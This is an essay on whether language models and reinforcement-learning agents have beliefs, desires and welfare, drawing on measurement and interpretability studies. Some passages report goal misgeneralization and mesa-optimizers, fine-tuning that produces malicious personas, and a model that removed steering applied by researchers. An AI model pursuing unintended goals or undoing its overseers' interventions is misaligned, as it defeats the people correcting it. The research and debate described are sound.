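1. People can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many conversations of that length.
2. Programmers could in principle write down every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and store them all.
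3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.
4. For an hour the machine talks as sensibly as its programmers would. Yet it only looks things up, and Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

The machine table for a frozen transformer is a look-up table too, with roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ entries. A machine that stored the bridge model's output for every text would give the same advice as the model itself. Interpretationism seems to imply that if one believes the bridge is open, so does the other.

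Block was asking what it means to call something intelligent, and for that purpose a machine that we can coherently describe is enough. He anticipated the objection that nobody could build the table, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Interpretationists can also accept the conclusion. Schwitzgebel points out that, on their view, even a creature made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who believed this. Schwitzgebel's own view is less committed to the conclusion, because the table might lack the conscious experiences that are part of the pattern.

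A more cautious reply adds a condition on how the system produces its behaviour, for example that it mustn't store a separate response for every possible input. This concedes that inner facts matter, but the concession is small, and behaviour can provide evidence that real networks meet the condition. A model with 70 billion weights cannot store 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ separate responses, so if it responds sensibly to a large random sample of new texts, it must use some of the same processing for many of them. Interventions can show this directly. Pushing one direction in the bridge model changes its advice about cars, bicycles and departure times together, whereas the same change to the table would require rewriting every entry. Block's machine is therefore a much better objection to defining belief by behaviour than to using behaviour as evidence of belief.

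### Sixteen questions and one number

The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder found a way to measure how well attributing a belief predicts what a language model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they collected 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients from a US health survey, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease;
- recorded games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out from the conversation who is secretly a werewolf;
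- social science experiments, where the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

Each model received 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under a stated rule. Four of these told the model to act if the probability was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. Four offered a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the event is real and loses one point otherwise. In the last four, missing a real case was 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a false alarm.

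Someone who wants the most points on average should accept a bet that wins *r* points or loses one whenever the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20 per cent when *r* is 4. The same threshold applies when a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder's hypothesis is that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P of acting depends on *z* as follows:

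ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), where β is greater than 0.

The fraction *z*/(1 − *z*) converts *z* to odds, so a *z* of 0.2 gives odds of 0.25, or one to four. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each prompt. Together they determine the threshold, the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time. β alone determines how sharply the choice changes around the threshold. If β is large, the model nearly always acts when *z* is just above the threshold and hardly ever when it is just below. If β is close to zero, *z* makes almost no difference. Because β is positive, a stronger belief can never make the model less likely to act. A second formula treats the stated probability as *z* plus random error.

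One of the patients was a 70-year-old man without diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Suppose his *z* is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, β is 2, and each threshold equals the value given by the rule. (These numbers are invented, and the real procedure allows any value of *z*.) The model accepts the bet that wins four points and declines the one that wins two.

If *z* is 0.3, the odds are 0.43, and the threshold for the four-point bet corresponds to odds of 0.25. The ratio of the first to the second, squared because β is 2, is 2.9. The model therefore accepts with odds of 2.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The other entries come from the same calculation.

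| | If *z* = 0.1 | If *z* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the four-point bet | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Declines the two-point bet | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Does both | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Screens him if a missed case costs nine times a false alarm | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The two answers are about 2.7 times as probable if *z* is 0.3 as they are under the other value, so the probability that *z* is 0.3 is now 0.73. An observer can then predict a decision the model hasn't made yet. The probability that the model screens him under the nine-to-one rule is 0.73 × 0.94 + 0.27 × 0.50, or about 0.82.

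Smolin and Wilder did this for nine models, testing the predictions on cases they hadn't used to estimate α and β. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, then predicted those answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is the proportion of pairs that the prediction puts in the right order, counting only pairs of cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

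Two further checks support the idea that one number is enough. If, say, bets depended on one thing and screening on another, adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions, but it didn't noticeably do so. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the decisions contained information about the truth that *z* had missed. If a model screened sick patients more often than healthy ones with the same *z*, it would be using information that the supposed belief left out. For capable models, this effect averaged below 5 per cent on their measure.

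They then made the test harder by using one α and one β for all the rules and building each rule's threshold into the equation. They estimated the two numbers from two kinds of rule and predicted decisions under the third. They also did this across the three domains, and across rules and domains at once. For the best models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. So someone who had watched a model apply thresholds and costs to patients and experiments could predict its bets about werewolves, given some of its other answers about the same game. People do something similar when they use what they know of a friend's beliefs to predict how the friend will act in a new situation.

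For the best models, a single stated probability also had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. Hofweber and colleagues had doubted that language models have credences, because the probabilities a model computes are for words, not propositions. This objection doesn't apply to *z*, because researchers infer it from the model's choices.

Weaker models behaved differently depending on how Smolin and Wilder framed a rule. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent threshold, though risk aversion might explain that. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model can still have a single degree of belief behind its answers without converting it into a probability and then applying the rule.

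### Noise instead of a hedge

In this framework, law 3 of the bridge model would be the claim that, for cases and prompts of a stated kind, the model recommends the bridge with a probability that depends on *z* in a specified way. Researchers can then estimate a number for Lewis's "so-and-so probability". As with Woodward's stated ranges, an empty hedge can't make the comma state qualify, because every failure lowers the score.

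But the noise covers everything that *z* leaves out, including a heavy truck, an unlucky random choice of token and a real failure to understand negation. Finding out whether the belief was absent or merely outweighed requires looking at the individual cases. The 16 prompts also don't cover the whole role of a belief. None of them is about the probability that the patient *doesn't* have kidney disease, so a model that has the same trouble with "not" as the bridge model could still score 0.95.

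A program that calculated risk with a separate formula for each domain and compared it with whatever threshold it was given would fit the equation better than any language model does, but few people would say that the program believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could correctly reply that a language model's behaviour is predictable over a much wider range, but these tests cover only three domains. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The prompts also supply the payoffs, so the tests do little to address the problem that many pairs of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour.

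We can't tell from a concordance of 0.9 alone whether the predictions are good enough. Smolin and Wilder point out that people's stated probabilities and choices are inconsistent too. Giving people the same 16 prompts would provide a useful standard, since it would be odd to demand more consistency from a network than from people, the believers we know best.

### Confidence that doesn't match action

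*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) found large gaps between how confident seven models seemed and what they did. The paper measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for a number, by sampling many answers to the same question, and by using the model's next-token probabilities.

In the first experiment, the models gave probabilities for future events, then saw the market's odds and bet up to $100 on the events. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o and its smaller version often did so less than half the time.

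The models might have had good reason to revise their estimates, because the market's odds are evidence. A model that first gave 70 per cent could sensibly lower its estimate on seeing that the market's odds imply 25. But if it moves only part of the way towards 25, it should still bet on "yes", so this explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. The models might instead have misunderstood betting. A model that puts an event at 60 per cent should bet against it when the market's odds imply 80, but it might bet on the event because that is the likelier outcome. Pal and colleagues first checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but neither outcome is likelier there, so the check couldn't reveal this mistake. Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid the first problem, since they state payoffs without revealing anyone else's opinion.

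One of the other two experiments let models use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. They generally searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and it disappeared for some models and measures. In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and its smaller version did best at defending confident answers and giving up doubtful ones, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models did no better than much smaller models. Models whose confidence matched their accuracy were hardly more consistent in their actions (average correlation 0.17).

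Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The usual measures may miss the confidence that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. Of the three measures, sampling fitted the models' actions best, which favours the first explanation. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the gap is much smaller in newer and more capable models, at least for single decisions.

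Two later studies report findings that seem to conflict but can both be true. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models gave informative confidence estimates but still answered nearly every question when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. These findings are compatible if a model's confidence determines which answers it is readiest to give, while its threshold for answering barely moves when the penalty rises. In Smolin and Wilder's equation, β would be large but α would hardly respond to the instructions. Such a model has something that works as a degree of belief but lacks the caution the prompt called for, which may reflect its preferences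 rather than its beliefs.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

Beliefs should also change sensibly when new evidence comes in, which Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts don't test. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem. Suppose the bridge model gives a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is closed, and rates a flood warning nine times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. After a warning, the odds that it is closed should rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

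Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departs from this rule. Some were almost exactly Bayesian. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, but often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about how evidence relates to the facts are wrong. If the bridge model went to 70 per cent after the warning, its three numbers would be inconsistent, but 70 might be closer to the truth because "nine times as likely" was a poor estimate. This kind of inconsistency is weak evidence that a model has no beliefs, but it does show that we can't assume every probability a model states is a report of a belief.

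*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models follow the theorem more closely. In the games that *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines, models began by updating in a roughly Bayesian way. But when beliefs were read from the models' activations, their agreement with Bayes' theorem fell to less than half its initial level by the tenth round, and by the third turn in more complicated games. A model that is predictable over single decisions may therefore be much less predictable over a long conversation.

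Researchers have also tested whether the probabilities a model gives at one time are consistent with each other. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that four models of the time made errors similar to people's. Since people have beliefs despite making such errors, the errors are a poor reason to deny that models have them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) also argues that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests consistency by asking for the probabilities of related future events, first separately and then all in a single conversation. The second test is weaker, because a model could pass it and still fail the first.

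Plain contradictions are a clearer sign of incoherence. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradict themselves when researchers ask the same unambiguous question many times, but narrowly fine-tuned models often do. If fine-tuning a model to implant a false belief makes it inconsistent in general, the belief could look shallow even if implanting it in a more coherent model would have worked.

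### The weights, a conversation or a persona

If a model's probabilities were consistent within each conversation but not between conversations, this would suggest that each conversation has its own believer. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan denied that a bare language model has beliefs but allowed that the idea at least makes sense for the larger system built around it. More recently, researchers have asked which part or use of such a system the beliefs belong to.

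Suppose one driver tells the bridge model that the bridge closed this morning, while another is getting directions across it. The same weights produce both conversations, so if the weights hold the beliefs, they hold two that conflict. Beliefs are also hard to assign to the chips that run the model, because one chip may serve many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas. For reasons like these, much of the literature favours the *virtual instance* as the holder of beliefs. This is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

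Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more forward. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some such links carry something like a plan. When Claude was asked for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it formed a representation of "rabbit" before starting the line. If a different model took over halfway through, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models involves one mind after another.

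Birch could answer that the links add nothing new, because the weights and the transcript together determine them. Beckmann and Butlin themselves point out that a new server running the same model can rebuild the links from the transcript with hardly any change. But one of their experiments shows that changing the stored activations can change the model's answers even when the transcript stays the same. They took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited only the activations stored for the model's own earlier turns. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a "language model" with the edited ones.

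However, whatever connects the steps doesn't guarantee a steady state of mind. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model had to choose something secretly and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's unstated choice tended to shift as the game went on, whereas a person would normally keep the same one in mind throughout.

A third candidate is the *persona*, a stable character with its own fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The usual persona is the helpful assistant. Another appears when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, and the model then sometimes gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have found directions in activation space that induce or suppress such personas. On one view, each stretch of a conversation with a single persona is a separate mind. On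 another, the assistant is one mind that appears in many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin take both views seriously but identify a drawback of the first. A persona that takes over mid-conversation has access to everything the previous one represented. The railway worker Phineas Gage kept his memories when an iron rod passed through his brain and drastically changed his character, and most people think he was still the same person. Beckmann and Butlin also report that convincing performances of historical figures left models' truth representations largely intact, while fine-tuning that produced a malicious persona changed them more. So a new role may change what a model writes without changing much of what it represents as true.

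Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure how far beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning also predicted decisions made after a different one, but usually less well than they predicted decisions made after the same one. Much of what a model treats as true is therefore shared across conversations with the same weights, but some of it depends on the conversation.

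For the bridge model, it would be natural to attribute the belief that the town has a bridge to every conversation, but the belief that the bridge closed this morning only to the conversation in which a driver mentioned the closure. Predictive success alone doesn't determine how finely to divide the system, because smaller units are usually at least as predictable as larger ones. Goldstein and Lederman therefore ask for the simplest attributions that still predict well, without dividing the system too finely. Someone who wants to know whether the model lied to a particular driver has to at least separate that driver's conversation from the others.

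## Goals and desires

The definition of the bridge model's belief had a second variable, *y*, for the desire that the driver get to the hospital fast. Chalmers notes that research on attitudes in networks has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge, so researchers know much less about *y* than about *x*.

### What a desire does

According to Chalmers, a system wants *p*, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. So Sydney wants a beer if she walks to the fridge believing there is one inside, even if the fridge is empty. This suggests we can test whether the bridge model wants the driver to arrive fast by telling it that the bridge has closed and checking whether it switches to the ring road. A program that always prints "take the bridge" has no such desire, even if the bridge is usually quicker.

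A desire is different from a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program scores a network's actions with a number, the reward, and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After training, the network can keep acting without anyone computing rewards, so any desires it has must be among its own states. The training objective, such as getting the highest average reward, likewise describes the training program rather than the network. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this with evolution, since most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

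An instruction in the prompt, such as "Get me there fast", is an input that may cause the corresponding desire, as law 2 says, but a model can read it and still pursue something else. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one square at a time through a small grid to a goal square. Some grids had a locked door and a key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The model may have wanted the key, but a mistaken belief that it would need the key explains the detours equally well.

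### One choice, two explanations

Suppose an agent built on the bridge model can book a driver a slot on the bridge for a fee of 3, with no refund if the bridge is closed. It books if its credence that the bridge is open, multiplied by the value it places on an early arrival, is more than 3. An agent with a credence of 0.8 and a value of 5 books, because the product is 4. An agent with a credence of 0.4 and a value of 10 also books, because the product is the same. Changing the fee doesn't distinguish them, because both book only when the fee is below 4.

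Other choices do distinguish the two agents. If a ferry is certain to get the driver there just as early and costs 7, only the agent that values arriving early at 10 will pay for it. Researchers could also offer a fixed prize and let each agent choose between winning it if the bridge is open and winning it through a lottery with a 60 per cent chance. The agent with a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is open should bet on the bridge, and the agent with a credence of 0.4 should choose the lottery, however much they want the prize. But these tests assume that the agents believe what they are told about the ferry and the lottery, and that they don't care about either for its own sake. Further choices narrow down the possible pairs of beliefs and desires, but never to just one. The scale of the values also stays arbitrary, because doubling every value and every fee would change no choice. Chalmers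 points out that degrees of desire, unlike credences, have no obvious absolute scale.

Looking inside the agents could help tell them apart. If researchers found the state that encodes the credence and set it to 0.5 in both agents, the products would be 2.5 and 5, and only the agent with the value of 10 would still book. They would first have to check that the state encodes the credence rather than the value, since raising either makes booking more likely. Raising the credence should also change the agent's advice to a cyclist who doesn't care when she arrives but wants to avoid a closed road. Raising the value should make the agent willing to pay more for the ferry.

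Finding the value is harder than finding the credence, because researchers can look up which sentences about capital cities are true but have no such list of a network's goals. Chalmers therefore thinks that extending probes to goals would require independent information about the goals.

The network's own choices could replace the list, but they also depend on its beliefs. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues describe this as an aversion to tedium, but a model that wanted to do well and expected to make more mistakes in a long list of words would choose the same way.

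Both explanations assume that the agent acts on what it believes and wants. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how far that is true of GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate what the model took its situation to be. To estimate the value *g* of each situation, they looked for the values that would make its observed moves most probable. The *belief–action gap* for a move *a* is then

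*R* = max E[*g*(*a′*)] − E[*g*(*a*)],

where E is the average over the situations the model might take itself to be in, and the maximum is over all four possible moves *a′*. A gap of zero means that no other move looked better to the model.

Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers made the model move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The probes' estimates of its situation became vaguer after reasoning, so the model didn't improve by locating itself more precisely. However, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Much of the gap could therefore come from poor estimates of what the model wanted. The method of estimating values also assumes that the model knew its true situation. Three of the model's collisions with walls are more direct evidence,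 though a small sample. In each, the model chose a direction that it correctly reported as blocked when asked.

### Cheese, boxes and targets

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. The network moves a mouse through mazes, and in training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

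A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the numbers were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single number out of the layer's 32,768 often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

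Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but they function more like a belief about where the cheese is. Convincing a hungry man that the cheese is in the cellar will send him there without changing what he wants. To find the desire, researchers would need to find a state that determines whether the mouse goes for the cheese while the channels continue to mark the cheese's location.

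More recent work looks at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without any built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

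They then designed levels that the player could solve by a short route or a long one, and changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each type, and the results depended on which of the network's three layers they changed.

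| Route changed | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own | 90 to 99% | 28 to 34% |
| A box's | 56 to 81% | 4 to 32% |

These states play much of the role of a plan or an intention. They don't seem to be the desire behind the plan, because the intervention changed only the means, and the boxes still ended up on the targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's plan can be used to predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network makes this plan. Some channels hold the planned moves, and the weights extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative numbers, which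 spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

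If this network wants boxes on targets, the best candidate for that desire is probably the weights that start a route at each target. It would be a standing desire, comparable to the standing beliefs that Chalmers locates in a network's weights. Researchers could test this by changing those weights so that routes start from another kind of square. If the network then planned competently to push boxes to those squares, the researchers would have changed its desire and little else.

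The network also shows how a desire can differ from the reward. In training, every step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a network that wanted reward would prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because its search completes that one first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. It behaves as if it wanted to save steps, but they found no separate value placed on doing so. They describe the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning, and regard the missing step penalty as a harmless difference between its goal and the reward.

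### Preferences in language models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used models' choices in place of the missing list of goals. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model carried out. From these choices they calculated a score for each of 6,000 tasks. A linear probe trained on 4,000 of them predicted the scores of 1,000 new tasks with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations along the probe's direction for one task and the opposite way for the other, the model chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, and about 1 per cent of the time when the pushes were reversed. Pushing along random directions had no effect.

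Steering with the direction could make Gemma choose tasks that went against the character it was playing, which counts against the idea that the direction only tracks instructions. The prompt does affect the probe's scores, however. By default, Gemma's answers to harmful requests scored lower than its answers to harmless ones, but the order reversed when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. The wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the same kind of probe showed no reversal on a separate model that only encodes text.

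Gilg and colleagues may have found a single, general state for desire, like the one Lewis wanted for belief, that marks whatever the current character prefers. But their experiments don't test whether this state combines with beliefs to produce action, because the model gets the task it prefers just by doing it and needs no belief about how to get it. Researchers could tell Gemma that typing "7" will bring up a certain task, and later that the number has changed to 4. If the state is a desire, steering it towards the task should make Gemma type 7 before the change and 4 afterwards.

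The probe also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma, although the researchers had trained it only on preferences between tasks. This makes sense if an assistant prefers saying true things. Researchers looking for a truth direction could therefore find a preference by mistake. Testing a model with a goal of deceiving someone would help to tell the two apart, because a preference, unlike a belief, should then favour the false statement.

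Knowing what a model believes can help explain why it seems not to pursue a goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistaken moves on the real grid were the best moves on the decoded map. Some would match by chance, since on an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Still, the model may have been trying to reach the goal and made many of these mistakes because it was wrong about where things were.

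They couldn't confirm that the model uses this map. Patching changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and doing so at the tokens that describe the grid is close to changing the prompt. Editing activations during the model's reasoning also gave Okcu and colleagues little control over its moves. When they moved written reasoning from one decision to another, the model chose its move according to the transferred text. So when a model reasons in writing, part of its plan may be in the text, as the party plan in Smallville was in a file.

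### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character jumps over obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this problem from rewarding the wrong thing, because the CoinRun agent got the reward if and only if it collected the coin.

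An agent that runs past the coin can also still have a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for a particular square with how probable it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary rule for moving. In a simple grid, this measure showed that an agent that went to the goal's former location was almost certainly goal-directed. The probability of being goal-directed was only 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

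Some of the agents reached the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the first agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A hedged law for the desire to get the coin would be that, normally, the agent goes to wherever the coin is. The agent may have wanted the coin during training and failed to get it later because conditions were no longer normal, or it may never have wanted the coin.

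If normal conditions are the usual conditions of use, the law is true while the coin is always at the end of the level, and false once people start putting it elsewhere. This would mean that the agent wanted the coin in training and lost the desire when someone moved it, even though its weights didn't change. This account also doesn't distinguish wanting the coin from wanting to reach the end of the level, because both lead to the same moves on the training levels.

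An account based on what training selected for gives the opposite answer about the test levels. Running to the right survived training because it led to the coin, so its function is to get the coin, and a normal condition for performing that function is that the coin is at the end of the level. On this account, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level is still aiming for it, much as a frog that snaps at a pellet is still trying to catch food. But this seems to confuse a desire's function with its object. A person can want dessert without wanting descendants, even though the taste for rich food exists because it helped people's ancestors reproduce.

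Evidence about causes is more useful here than either account. A desire for the coin should combine with some state that tracks where the coin is. The agents have a critic, a part that learns to predict reward, which Langosco and colleagues tested on 950 images from the game. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, but whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The critic guides training and doesn't choose the moves, so its predictions aren't the agent's desires. On levels where the character could pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the character ran through the wall all 114 times. Both results suggest that the coin had little influence on the agent, and therefore that the agent never wanted it.

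Results from other agents make it harder to blame unfamiliar conditions when an agent fails to pursue the coin. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later pursued coins anywhere in the level, including the middle, where they had never seen one. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made their agents much better at pursuing it.

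The maze network is a more mixed case. It has states that track the cheese and affect its route, but it goes to the cheese only in some mazes. Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the distance between the mouse and the cheese, to predict whether it would do so. Their predictions were 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The ceteris paribus clause can therefore be replaced with a rough range of conditions, and it is reasonable to say that the network wants the cheese when the cheese is near.

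Training sometimes leaves open what an agent wants. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how strongly agents pursue particular colours and shapes after training on one goal and then another. Agents trained on a greater variety of features later pursued more kinds of object. A ranking of features may describe what such an agent wants better than a single goal does.

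### From desires to welfare

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing. Applied to the agent in Smallville that planned a party, one version of their argument goes like this:

1. Things go better for an individual if it gets what it wants.
2. A state is a desire if it plays the functional role of a desire.
3. The agent's stored goal of holding a Valentine's Day party plays that role, since it leads the agent to invite people, given what the agent has recorded about them.
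4. So it is better for the agent if the party takes place.

They don't claim to have proved this, but they think it is likely enough to affect how people should treat such systems. They also argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is more cautious. It treats as one important view the idea that something can be harmed if it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated, but allows that harm may also require full consciousness.

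Critics can accept that the agent has a desire in the functional sense but reject the first step for anything that can't feel. If thwarting a goal were always bad for the system that has it, opening a window in winter would be bad for Chalmers's thermostat. A functionalist can reply that a thermostat's states do too little of what desires do to count as desires. But the Sokoban network makes plans and abandons bad ones, and few people would think that failing a level is bad for it.

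Defenders of the first step can point out that people's desires can be satisfied without their feeling it. A woman who wants her daughter to be safe has what she wants if the daughter is safe abroad, even if no news ever reaches her. Many people would say that this is good for her. But the woman is able to feel, so the example shows at most that she can benefit without noticing. Whether something that never feels anything can benefit at all is still open. The example seems only to shift the disagreement to that question, which no experiment on the role of a desire could settle.

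Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested for something closer to feeling. They had a model reprocess passages it had written about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". During the passages about one zone, they steered the model along a direction that separates descriptions of pleasant states from descriptions of unpleasant ones. With the steering off, they then asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same every time, so only the stored activations could affect the choice. In five of the seven models, steering toward the pleasant end reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone, and steering toward the unpleasant end made it less likely.

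The effect was almost absent in a model with only pretraining, and appeared mainly when developers fine-tuned the model on preferred answers. One model could also turn off steering that the researchers had applied. It often removed negative steering, and more often than it removed steering in random directions, but it showed no tendency to steer itself positively.

Biologists use similar evidence with animals, counting a state as bad if the animal works to escape it. But this evidence is still about the state's role, so a critic who thinks a role without feeling isn't enough can accept all of it. The effect was also about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone, which suggests that the stored activations weren't a record of how the model itself had felt. Berg and Kaiser think the model represents the zone as good or bad for anyone, and they leave open whether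 any experience is involved.

People who think having desires is enough for a system to have welfare would need to know what the system wants to tell what is good for it. Gemma's preferences partly reverse when it plays an evil character, so an outcome that satisfies one character's preferences may frustrate another's. Getting the coin is good for the CoinRun agent if its desires depend on what training selected for. If they depend on what guides its moves, it is better off running to the end of the level, whether or not it gets the coin.
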